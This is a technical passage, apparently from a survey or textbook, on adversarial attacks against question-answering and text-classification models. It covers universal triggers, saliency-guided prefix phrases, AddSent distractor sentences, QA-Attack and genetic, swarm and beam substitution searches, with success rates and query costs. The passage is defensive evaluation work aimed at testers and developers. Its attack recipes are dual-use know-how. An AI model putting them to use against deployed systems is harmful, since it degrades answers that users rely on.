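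For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. The targets were "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". They placed the whole phrase, called a trigger, in front of the passage and counted a success only if the model returned exactly the target. The search used gradients from BiDAF, an older question-answering model. They also tested the triggers on three other models without using those models' gradients. Two of these are variants of BiDAF, one with context-dependent embeddings (ELMo) and one with an added character-level component. The table gives success rates in per cent.

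| Question type | Questions | BiDAF, target only | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet | ELMo | Character model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The words around the target made a large difference on BiDAF, especially for "why" questions, but mattered less on some of the other models. For "when" questions, QANet returned the bare target 19.2% of the time and the target within the full trigger 20.8% of the time, so the search added almost nothing to the transfer there. Wallace and colleagues also report 72.9% for "why" questions on the ELMo model, but they shortened that trigger by querying the ELMo model while removing words.

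These models seem to choose an answer largely by its type. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers fooled BiDAF on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions. The exact target also made little difference, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger raised its success rate only from 46.7% to 49.2%. These results show developers that BiDAF pays too little attention to the rest of the question, which an attack on a single question could not have established.

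### What the words reveal about the training data

Wallace and colleagues compared their triggers with the training data using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

On SNLI, most trigger words ranked near the top by PMI with the label they produced, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. Taking high-PMI words directly from the data also worked as an attack. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first, to 2.3%. A developer could find that cue by counting words, without computing gradients.

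Counting words was much less useful for SQuAD. The trigger contains "because", the word most typical of the text just before the answer to a "why" question. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words alone, the best of twenty attempts fooled BiDAF on 25.5% of "who" questions and none of the "why" questions. The fault is in how the model combines the question with the passage, so a list of frequent words can't fully describe it.

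| | XAI-Attack | Universal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Predicted labels | Weights and gradients for the search, none to reuse the phrase |
| Data | Labelled texts held out from training | A set of inputs and a target answer |
| Result | Single real words | A phrase, often meaningless |
| Lead for the developer | Words to look up in the training data | Words to look up, or a rule such as matching the question type |

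XAI-Attack's words are easier for a developer to use when repairing a dataset. "Strain" leads directly to 106 training examples, while "zoning tapping fiennes" is hard to interpret. Neither method produces natural sentences, since even one stray word at the front is ungrammatical. Simple filters can easily detect the older triggers, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which aims to find more sensible ones and retrain on them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced universal triggers that looked natural to people.

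A word can be associated with a label in the data without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a model relied on such cues by removing them instead of inserting them. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, kept those that statistical tests associated with a label, and then had texts rewritten to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. If the tested model's probability for the associated label then fell, it had been using the pattern. Of 100 rewrites checked, 94 had kept the correct label.

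BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten in the data. None of the five patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on SST-2 had a significant effect. They had expected this because those patterns were ordinary sentiment words, but they tried only one training run of one model.

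Removing a word shows whether the model's existing predictions depend on it, and inserting the word shows whether it can overturn predictions based on other evidence. A developer who finds a suspicious word should try both, with neutral words of similar frequency as a control.

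## Attacking question-answering systems through the words they ignore

Most of the attacks described so far target words that a model relies on. A question-answering system can also fail in the opposite way, by giving almost no weight to a word that should decide the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues built attacks around both faults. They studied three systems, one each for questions about images, tables and passages of text. These systems were at or near the state of the art in 2018, so the figures don't describe current ones.

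### From scores to attacks

The tester computes Integrated Gradients scores for the words in ordinary test questions, then compares each word's score with how much the word matters to the question's meaning. This comparison requires no knowledge of the model, since almost anyone can tell that "symmetrical" matters in a question about symmetry and that "in" does not. Each mismatch suggests an edit whose result the tester can predict.

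| Pattern in the scores | Edit | Result that confirms the fault |
|---|---|---|
| An important word scores low | Replace it with a word that changes the meaning | The answer stays the same |
| An empty word scores high | Add it to other questions in a harmless phrase | The answer changes |
| An empty word scores high | Delete it | The answer changes |
| The same few words score highest in most questions | Delete all other words | Accuracy stays high |

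In the question about the white bricks, for example, words other than "symmetrical" had low scores too. The system also answered "very" to "how soon are the bricks fading on either side of the building" and to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

### Questions about images

The visual system chose among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data and was 61.1% accurate. To see how many words it needed, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often each had the highest score in a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and measured accuracy again. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy.

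That result is less dramatic given that the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, answering about 27% of questions correctly. Keeping only "color" empties every question that lacks the word, so the gain over this baseline comes only from questions about colour. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the system relies largely on the image. The test can't fully separate this from guessing common answers, because a system that always answered "yes" would also get some questions right.

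The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the system uses such words to determine the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then picks an answer of that type to suit the image. This would explain why it can ignore most nouns.

To test the neglect of nouns directly, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "tweet", "childhood" or "copyrights". On average over ten such nouns, the system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This figure needs careful interpretation, because a question about the colour of a tweet may have no right answer, yet the system must still choose one. On yes/no questions, even a system that guessed at random would repeat its answer about half the time. A separate figure for the other questions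 would have made the experiment stronger.

### Control phrases

The strongest attack exploited the opposite fault, giving weight to empty words. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote short phrases that contain high-scoring words but add nothing to what is being asked, and put them in front of every question. As with universal triggers, they used the same phrase for all inputs, but they wrote theirs by hand and made them readable. They used phrases with low-scoring words as controls.

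| Phrase in front of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| All three attacks combined | 19% |
| Control: tell me | 51.3% |
| Control: answer this | 55.7% |
| Control: answer this for me | 49.8% |
| All three controls combined | 46.9% |

Without the controls, the attack would prove little about the scores. Any added phrase might confuse the system, because it learned from questions that rarely start with such phrases. The control phrases did lower its performance by 5 to 11 points, but the attack phrases lowered it by 26 to 29. Only the difference between the two groups is evidence that the scores identified words with an unusual effect.

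Two of the control phrases have only two words, while the attack phrases have four to six, so length could explain part of the gap. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and their results still differ by 17 points. A better experiment would use many phrases of each kind, matched for length and word frequency.

### What combining attacks does to the figure

The combined figure of 19%, which Mudrakarta and colleagues call the union of the attacks, is much lower than the accuracy under any single phrase. In a union, a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase:

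A_union = (1/N) × Σ_q min_k v(q, k),

where N is the number of questions and v(q, k) is the score for question q with phrase k. Adding another phrase can lower this figure but never raise it. If the three attack phrases had all broken the same questions, the union would have been 31.7%, the result for the strongest phrase. If each had broken a random share of the questions that the system originally got right, independently of the others, it would have been about 10%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the phrases overlap in the questions they break but are far from interchangeable.

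A union is the right measure if an attacker can try several phrases and keep whichever works. The single-phrase results show what happens when a user adds just one. The choice also affects the gap between attack and control, which is 18 points for the strongest phrase of each kind but 28 points for the unions. Comparing unions is fair only when both contain the same number of attempts, as they do here.

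### Questions about tables

The table system, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a four-step program, each step with an operation and a column. To find the person with the lowest score, for example, the program selects the minimum in the score column and prints the name from that row. The dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables, and the system answered 33.5% of the validation questions correctly. Mudrakarta and colleagues scored the words by their effect on each choice of operation or column, because the system's errors arise in those choices.

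For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", the system chose the operation "first", which takes the top row. "Gold" counted towards this choice with a score of 0.98, while "most" counted against it with a score of −0.62. With an empty question, the system would have chosen "max", the correct operation for this question. Using "first" still gave the right answer, but only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals.

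A tester can expose this kind of luck by changing the order of the rows, which shouldn't affect the answer. Other researchers had made a perturbed version of the validation tables, and the system's accuracy on it was 23%. When the question was empty, the system chose operations that matched 36.9% of its original ones, another sign of how much it relied on the table. On medal tables it tended to leave out the last row, presumably because many such tables end with a total. If a table has no total, the last row is a nation, and the system may drop the correct answer.

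The added phrases did even more damage than in the visual system. The table gives accuracy with each phrase before or after the question.

| Phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Control: please answer | 32.3% | 30.7% |
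| Control: do you know | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Together, the four attack phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the two controls cut it to 27.1%. This comparison favours the attack, because it had twice as many phrases to try. Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that just two of the attack phrases cut accuracy to 5.6%, which is still far below the 27.1% for the same number of controls.

They also deleted stop words (common words such as "a", "at" and "the"). In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it made the answer wrong. Deleting stop words throughout lowered accuracy to 28.5%. However, they tried this only on questions that the system had answered correctly, so the deletions could not raise accuracy. Their list of stop words also includes "only" and "from", which sometimes affect a question's meaning.

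### AddSent: distracting sentences

For passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues started from the attack by Jia and Liang that produced the sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV. The attack, AddSent, leaves the question alone and adds a sentence that resembles an answer to it. It works in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with close neighbours in an embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
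2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar independently, and three others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

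AddSent then runs the model with each approved sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent, a variant that does not query the model, picks an approved sentence at random. AddSent caused the drop in average F1 from 75 to 36 described earlier, and AddOneSent lowered the average to about 47.

When the four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely failed, their answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Jia and Liang also read 100 sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that could count as a real answer to the question.

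People scored an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The drop is larger with AddSent partly because it keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and even careful readers are likely to make a mistake on at least one of them. When people made new mistakes, their answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

The attack was much more effective when it used words from the question. In another variant, Jia and Liang searched for any ten words that would mislead the model, whether or not they formed a sentence. The average F1 of four systems fell to 6.7 when the search could use words from the question, but only to 46.1 when it was limited to common words. AddSent also failed more often on short questions, where changing a single word may remove most of the resemblance between the added sentence and the question.

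The original attack is no longer a hard test for a model trained to resist it. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that after targeted training, a model with 110 million parameters reached an exact match score of 89.89% on AddSent and 90.73% on ordinary SQuAD. Distracting text still affected much larger models in 2024, when *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* reported that adding four misleading but plausible paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points.

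### Predicting which distracting sentences will work

AddSent chooses its replacements without looking at the model, so it sometimes replaces the words the model relies on most. The added sentence then lacks the words that would have led the model to take an answer from it. Mudrakarta and colleagues used saliency scores to test this idea on QANet, a passage-reading system with an F1 of 84.6.

In a question about whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low score. AddSent's sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the model, as one would expect if the model gave little weight to the word that had changed. By contrast, "Australia" scored high in a question about where the state of Victoria ranks in Australia, and a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool the model.

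Mudrakarta and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a question the model had originally answered correctly and an added sentence. AddSent succeeded on 508 of them. It failed on 63% of the pairs in which the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, compared with 40% of the others.

Those percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600 pairs, since 0.63 × 400 + 0.40 × 600 = 492. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would be right in about 252 + 360 = 612 cases, or 61%, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Ye and colleagues later got a similar result with Integrated Gradients on the same kind of attack, where 61.6% of their predictions were correct. The scores therefore help predict how an attack will turn out, but many of the predictions are still wrong.

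Part of the effect may come from word overlap rather than saliency. A sentence missing an important noun also shares fewer words with the question, and greater overlap alone makes AddSent more effective. A tester could check this by comparing sentences missing a high-scoring noun with sentences missing a low-scoring one, but Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The same pattern suggests how to repair an attack that has failed. One question was "Who was Count of Melfi", and AddSent had added "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco." The model kept its correct answer. The replacement had removed "Melfi", a noun with a high score, so Mudrakarta and colleagues put it back:

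"Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi."

The model then gave a wrong answer. The repaired sentence still doesn't answer the question, because a mayor is not a count, so the correct answer hadn't changed. The failed and successful attacks differ by only one word, so that word explains the different results.

In three of the five published examples of repairs, including the one about Australia, the new sentence also moved to the front of the passage, so its position may have helped the attack succeed. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report how many repairs they tried or how many worked. Each restored word also brings the sentence closer to a real answer, so people have to check again that it doesn't contradict the passage.

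### Questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applies the prefix attack to VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. The questions were spoken aloud and are often conversational, which makes a harmless introductory phrase more plausible. Many have no answer because the photograph is unsuitable or doesn't show what the person asked about, and a system can then reply "unanswerable".

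VizWiz is too small to give reliable scores for common words, so Halbe computed the scores with a different model on a larger dataset. The words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" scored consistently high. Halbe wrote phrases using these words and tested them on Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz competition.

| Phrase in front of the question | Accuracy | Replies of "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|
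| None | 53% | 58% |
| guide me on this | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| answer this for me | 46.3% | 82.7% |
| in not a lot of words | 44.7% | 85.2% |
| what is the answer to | 43.5% | 86.1% |
| in not many words | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| in not many words, what is the answer to | 38.2% | 97.1% |

With an empty question, Pythia was 35.4% accurate, so the longest phrase removed most of the benefit of having a question. The accuracy figures understate the damage to users because "unanswerable" is the correct reply to many of these questions. A system that gives this reply almost every time helps almost nobody but still scores fairly well.

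The experiment is weaker evidence for saliency scores than the 2018 one because it has no low-scoring control phrases. "Answer this for me" was a control in 2018 but is one of the attacks here. Without controls, the drop could come from the added length or from Pythia's general tendency to fail on unfamiliar wording.

Other results in the paper make the second explanation plausible. When Halbe replaced words with low-scoring ones that changed the meaning, Pythia mostly replied "unanswerable", and it gave the same reply to over 90% of questions about objects absent from the images. Halbe counts both results as robustness, but a system that replies "unanswerable" to anything unusual would pass these tests and fail the prefix test for the same reason. Testers should therefore try both edits that preserve a question's meaning and edits that change it on the same questions, and count a system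 as robust only if it reacts differently to the two kinds.

### QA-Attack: combining attention and deletion

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* presents QA-Attack, which changes words in the passage instead of the question and targets words the model relies on, not ones it neglects. The attack gives each passage word a deletion score and an attention score, which is the average attention the word receives when a question-answering model processes the passage and question together. It puts the two scores on a common scale, adds them, and selects the five words with the highest totals. BERT then proposes two replacements for each selected word, and the attack keeps the successful version that shifts the model's output most.

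The researchers tested QA-Attack on SQuAD, which has open-ended questions, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. They compared it with several attacks, including a version of TextFooler adapted to edit only the passage. The table lists F1 scores.

| Model | Questions | Before the attack | TextFooler | QA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Open | 88.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| T5 | Yes/no | 85.2 | 20.1 | 8.6 |
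| BERT | Open | 88.5 | 23.0 | 6.4 |
| BERT | Yes/no | 80.4 | 33.0 | 18.4 |
| LongT5 | Open | 89.5 | 35.3 | 7.4 |
| LongT5 | Yes/no | 86.1 | 33.0 | 17.7 |

These results look extremely strong, but they show signs of error, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain. An exact match always earns an F1 of 1, so under the usual definitions the exact-match score can't be higher than F1. Yet for BERT on SQuAD, the reported exact match after QA-Attack is 13.3, about twice the F1. With one-word answers such as "yes", the two measures should be identical, but for T5 on BoolQ they are 8.6 and 13.9. The TextFooler results on BoolQ are also the same for BERT and LongT5 on all five reported measures, to two decimal places.

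It is also unclear whether the edited passages are valid, because the researchers did not have people check them. Some edits seem harmless. In an example from the 2024 version, a passage saying that a film's director was "inspired by real-life events" was changed to say "influenced by real-life incidents". After this and a few similar edits, the model no longer agreed that the film was based on a true story. In another example, the question asked who ruled the Duchy of Normandy, and the attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in the passage. The model then answered "William I of Normandy", which is what the edited passage implies.

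Yes/no questions are especially prone to this problem. The researchers note that changing "always" to "sometimes" can invert the correct answer. When it does, a model that changes its answer is correct, but the attack is wrongly counted as a success.

For a tester, the most useful results may be that combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone, and that giving more weight to attention weakened the attack less than giving more weight to deletion. The second result is somewhat surprising, because raw attention explains predictions poorly elsewhere. Attention may help here because it links the passage to the question in a question-answering model, and so helps to locate the relevant part of a long text. The other figures contain inconsistencies, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

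### The same faults in newer visual models

Current systems that answer questions about images are much more capable than the 2018 system, but researchers still find both oversensitivity and overstability in them. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that harmless rephrasings and shifts of a few pixels often changed the answers of models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant descriptive details to questions, a method similar to the prefix attack, lowered the accuracy of three recent models in most cases.

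Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested a change that should always reverse the answer. They asked eight models with seven to nine billion parameters whether two things in a picture had the same colour or material, and then whether the colour or material was different. On average, the two answers contradicted each other for 31.4% of 670 questions.

A contradiction of this kind proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the model ignored the changed word, because the model may favour "yes" or "no". Wu and Latecki found strong preferences, with one model right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed and only 25.6% of those that matched. They also asked the models to describe each object separately. Comparing the two descriptions gave the right answer in 66.3% of the cases where the direct answer had been wrong, so most of those errors did not come from failing to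 see the objects.

Other models neglect the image instead. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) gradually blurred images and found that a substantial share of answers never changed and still counted as correct. Examining only the question words would miss this, so it is worth running the model once with an empty question and once with a blank or blurred image.

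None of these four studies used saliency scores to choose its edits. They are evidence that the faults persist, but they don't show whether attribution would find those faults faster than ordinary rewording does.

### Are the questions too unnatural to matter?

The attacks can produce questions that few people would ask, such as how fast some bricks are speaking. A developer could reasonably object that a system needn't handle such questions well, and that a fall in accuracy from 61.1% to 19% doesn't predict performance in real use. Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their attacks may seem unrealistic but argue that the underlying weaknesses still affect users. A system that ignores important words is unsafe because somebody will eventually ask a question whose answer depends on one of them.

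Their reply is most convincing for the deletion of stop words, since people often leave these out when they use search engines. Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) studied this habit with LIME in *How much should you ask?* Much as in input reduction, they removed the lowest-scoring words from SQuAD questions one at a time to find the shortest version that the system still answered correctly. It still answered "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" correctly when the question was cut to "type", and 32% of the shortest working questions were a single word. They used a lenient standard, counting any answer that contained one word of the reference as correct.

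Basaj and colleagues trace part of this behaviour to the dataset. A short passage on one topic may mention only one "type" of anything, so a system can find the answer from that keyword alone. For someone who types "type of rock Grand Canyon", a system that ignores grammar is convenient. It becomes a problem when the passage describes two types of rock and the system ignores the word that distinguishes them. The questions about bricks test for this problem, and their oddness doesn't make the diagnosis less valid.

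Results from artificial attacks poorly predict how models will handle natural changes to a text. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) argue that artificial edits poorly reflect how texts really change, and they replaced SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's editing history. The F1 scores of BERT and similar models fell by at most about 1.5% overall in relative terms, far less than under AddSent.

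Wu and colleagues also tested large language models on questions where natural edits had caused such models to fail, and the large models' scores fell by up to 28.28%. These questions were selected for being difficult, so this figure too overstates the effect of a typical edit. But the failures did come from natural edits, and people could still answer 86% of the 210 such cases they checked. A developer who wants to estimate everyday accuracy should therefore sample real rewordings, and use the guided attacks to find which words the system ignores.

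## Comparing guided attacks with random and gradient-free search

Computing saliency scores requires extra queries or access to gradients. Using them is worthwhile only if the attack does better than a search without the scores.

A fair comparison of search methods keeps the search space the same. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, loosened the filters of a genetic attack on a BERT classifier of film reviews. The attack's success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but people still gave the original label to only 56.5% of the successfully attacked texts, down from 74.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives valid attacks on about 49% of texts before the change and 47% after.

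### The alternatives step by step

**Random order** is the simplest control. The attack shuffles the words, which takes no queries, instead of ranking them. It otherwise works like the ranked attack.

**Exhaustive greedy search** tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best edit, and then tests all the remaining words again. **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best b altered texts at each step. Suppose the two best first edits lower the probability of the correct label to 0.70 and 0.75. After the 0.70 edit, no second edit brings it below 0.55, but after the 0.75 edit, one brings it to 0.45. Greedy search keeps only the 0.70 edit and needs at least three edits in total, while beam search with b = 2 keeps both and finds the successful pair.

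**Genetic search** evolves a population of altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues used 60 texts and at most 20 generations:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and replace one random word in each. The attack collects up to eight near neighbours of the word, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of a chosen wrong label.
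2. Run the model on all the copies. If the best one gets the wrong label, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the best copy unchanged and create 59 new ones. Each has two parents, with higher-scoring copies more likely to be chosen, and takes each of its words from one parent or the other at random.
4. Replace one more word in each new copy and return to step 2.

Combining parents can bring together edits made in different copies. If one copy reads "an absorbing and clever film" and another "a gripping and canny film", their child may contain both "absorbing" and "canny".

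On IMDB reviews, this attack succeeded 97% of the time. A greedy baseline that applied the same replacement step without a population succeeded 52% of the time and changed more words. But neither method ranked words by importance, so the result shows only that a population helps a search that doesn't rank words.

**Particle swarm optimisation** also uses a population, but each altered text, or particle, keeps a record of the best version it has reached. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the best version in the whole swarm. The probability of attempting the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, and the probability of attempting the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore separately at first and converge later. Once a particle moves, it copies the word at position d with probability sigmoid(v_d), where

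v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) × [D(own best) + D(swarm best)].

D is 1 if the particle's word differs from the word in that version and −1 if it is the same, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If ω = 0.5, v_d = 0 and the particle's word differs from the word in both best versions, the new v_d is 1 and the chance of copying is 73%. The formula in Zang and colleagues' paper reverses the signs of D, which is probably a misprint, because it would make a particle least likely to copy the words it lacks. After these moves, the attack may replace a random word, with a probability that falls to zero once half the words have changed.

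Zang and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, using WordNet synonyms with every search method. Swarm search fooled the model on 96.2% of reviews, genetic search on 92.9%, and a greedy attack that ranks words by saliency on 73.0%. The researchers gave no query counts, so swarm search may have succeeded more often simply because it made many more attempts.

### How the number of queries grows

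Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries grows for a text of W words with up to T substitutes per word. The last two columns of the table use these formulas with T = 10, a beam of width b = 8, and a population of p = 60 over g = 20 rounds.

| Search | Growth | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked or random order | W × T | 200 | 2,000 |
| Exhaustive greedy | W² × T | 4,000 | 400,000 |
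| Beam | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

Actual searches usually take far fewer queries than the formulas give because they stop at the first success and many words have few substitutes. The formulas are more useful for predicting how the number of queries grows with text length. A text ten times as long takes about ten times as many queries with a ranked attack and a hundred times as many with beam search. The formula for genetic search doesn't include length, but the search can still take more generations to fool a model on longer texts. With one set of substitutes, successful genetic attacks on BERT averaged 78 queries on the short sentence pairs of SNLI and 5,098 on the much longer Yelp reviews.

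Deletion ranking requires one query per word before the first edit. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) therefore tests ways to select words with fewer queries, on models including Llama 3.

A tester who attacks many texts can save queries by using results from earlier attacks to rank the words in later texts. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, train a simple classifier on earlier queries to predict which words tend to appear in successful attacks, then rank the next text's words by those predictions. On IMDB, this cut TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 430, while accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 12.1%. The reviews average 215 words, so skipping the deletion step, which uses one query per word, explains less than a third of the saving. The rest presumably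 came from reaching vulnerable words or finding successful edits sooner. However, the attack changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%.

### The benchmark with a fixed search space

Yoo and colleagues ran the different searches on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints. They used three search spaces, all of which required the new word to be the same part of speech:

- Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, with minimum similarities of 0.9 for both the word and the whole text.
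- Substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word by its basic units of meaning, with a minimum text similarity of 0.9.
- WordNet synonyms, with a minimum text similarity of 0.9 under a different measure.

The table gives the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each cell shows the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
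|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 | 53.7%, 94 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Exhaustive greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

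How much saliency helps depends heavily on the search space. With embeddings, gradient ranking succeeded 3.3 points more often than random order with about the same number of queries. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain part of that gap. With WordNet, ranking made almost no difference to success, though gradient ranking used somewhat fewer queries. With HowNet, deletion ranking beat random order by almost 20 points with only 85 more queries.

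The number of substitutes may explain the difference. On IMDB reviews, Zang and colleagues found an average of 13.92 substitutes per word with HowNet and 3.55 with WordNet. For "pie", they found more than 60 with HowNet, including "cake", "pizza" and "popcorn", and none with WordNet. When nearly every word has a substitute, an attack that edits words in random order may change many unimportant words and reach the limit on text similarity before it gets to the important ones. It has fewer chances to waste edits when there are few substitutes. Yoo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

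Gradient ranking did much worse than deletion ranking with HowNet, and on SNLI it did even worse than random order, at 68.4% compared with 82.6%. A HowNet substitute can be far from the original word, so deletion, which is also a large change, may predict its effect better than the gradient does. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion and unknown-token ranking did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. A tester with white-box access should therefore also try deletion ranking if the query limit allows.

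The searches that used more queries found weaknesses that the ranked attacks missed. With embeddings, the swarm's success rate on the reviews was 14.0 percentage points higher than gradient ranking's, but it took about 370 times as many queries per success. Its advantage over beam search was usually small. Across all the experiments, its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average, while it needed 6.3 times as many queries even with one outlier left out. Genetic search had the worst tradeoff between queries and success. It used more queries than the width-8 beam in 11 of the 15 combinations and achieved a higher success rate in only one. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) similarly reports that genetic and beam search needed almost ten times as many queries as unknown-token ranking, with little or no gain in success.

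Exhaustive search is easier to justify on short texts. In attacks that used HowNet substitutes on single sentences from film reviews, deletion ranking fooled BERT on 53.6% of texts with 59 queries, while exhaustive greedy search fooled it on 78.6% with 214.

Exhaustive searches also change fewer words. On the Yelp reviews where every search succeeded using embeddings, unknown-token ranking changed 6.5% of the words, compared with 3.4% for exhaustive greedy search and 3.2% for beam search with a width of 8.

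These query counts leave out failed attacks, which often run until they have no edits left to try. When two-thirds of the attacks fail, as with ranking in the embedding space, the total number of queries can be much higher than you would expect from the averages. Yoo and colleagues therefore also measured success under fixed query limits. Random order and gradient ranking did best at the smallest limits because they don't use a query on each word before starting. Deletion ranking beat random order at all other limits, and on film and Yelp reviews exhaustive greedy and beam search beat the ranked attacks once the limit was high enough.

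### How much the order matters, and how much the substitute

All of these ranked attacks also used the model's output to guide the choice of substitute. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) added a baseline that picks both the word and its substitute at random, and keeps the substitute only if it moves the model's output towards an error. The table gives success rates and average numbers of queries against BERT under the strict embedding constraints.

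| Order of words | Substitute | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 11.5%, 5.4 | 10.1%, 2.6 |
| Random | Best available | 16.8%, 12.5 | 18.3%, 5.0 |
| Unknown-token ranking | Best available | 17.8%, 30.1 | 19.6%, 26.2 |

Choosing the best substitute added 5.3 points on film reviews and 8.2 on SNLI. Ranking the words then added only 1.0 and 1.3 points, but it more than doubled the number of queries on film reviews and increased it fivefold on SNLI.

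A search has few options in this space. Berger and colleagues calculated that, at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 neighbours, and words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average. The other constraints remove some of these neighbours. Berger and colleagues conclude that such strict constraints prevent a meaningful comparison of search methods.

Removing the constraints also hides differences in success rate. When the attacks could replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours, both random order and unknown-token ranking fooled BERT on 99.6% of film reviews. Ranking still reduced the share of words changed from 20.2% to 16.6%. Testers should therefore also compare the number of edits when success rates are all near 100%.

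### Gradient-chosen and random tokens at the same positions

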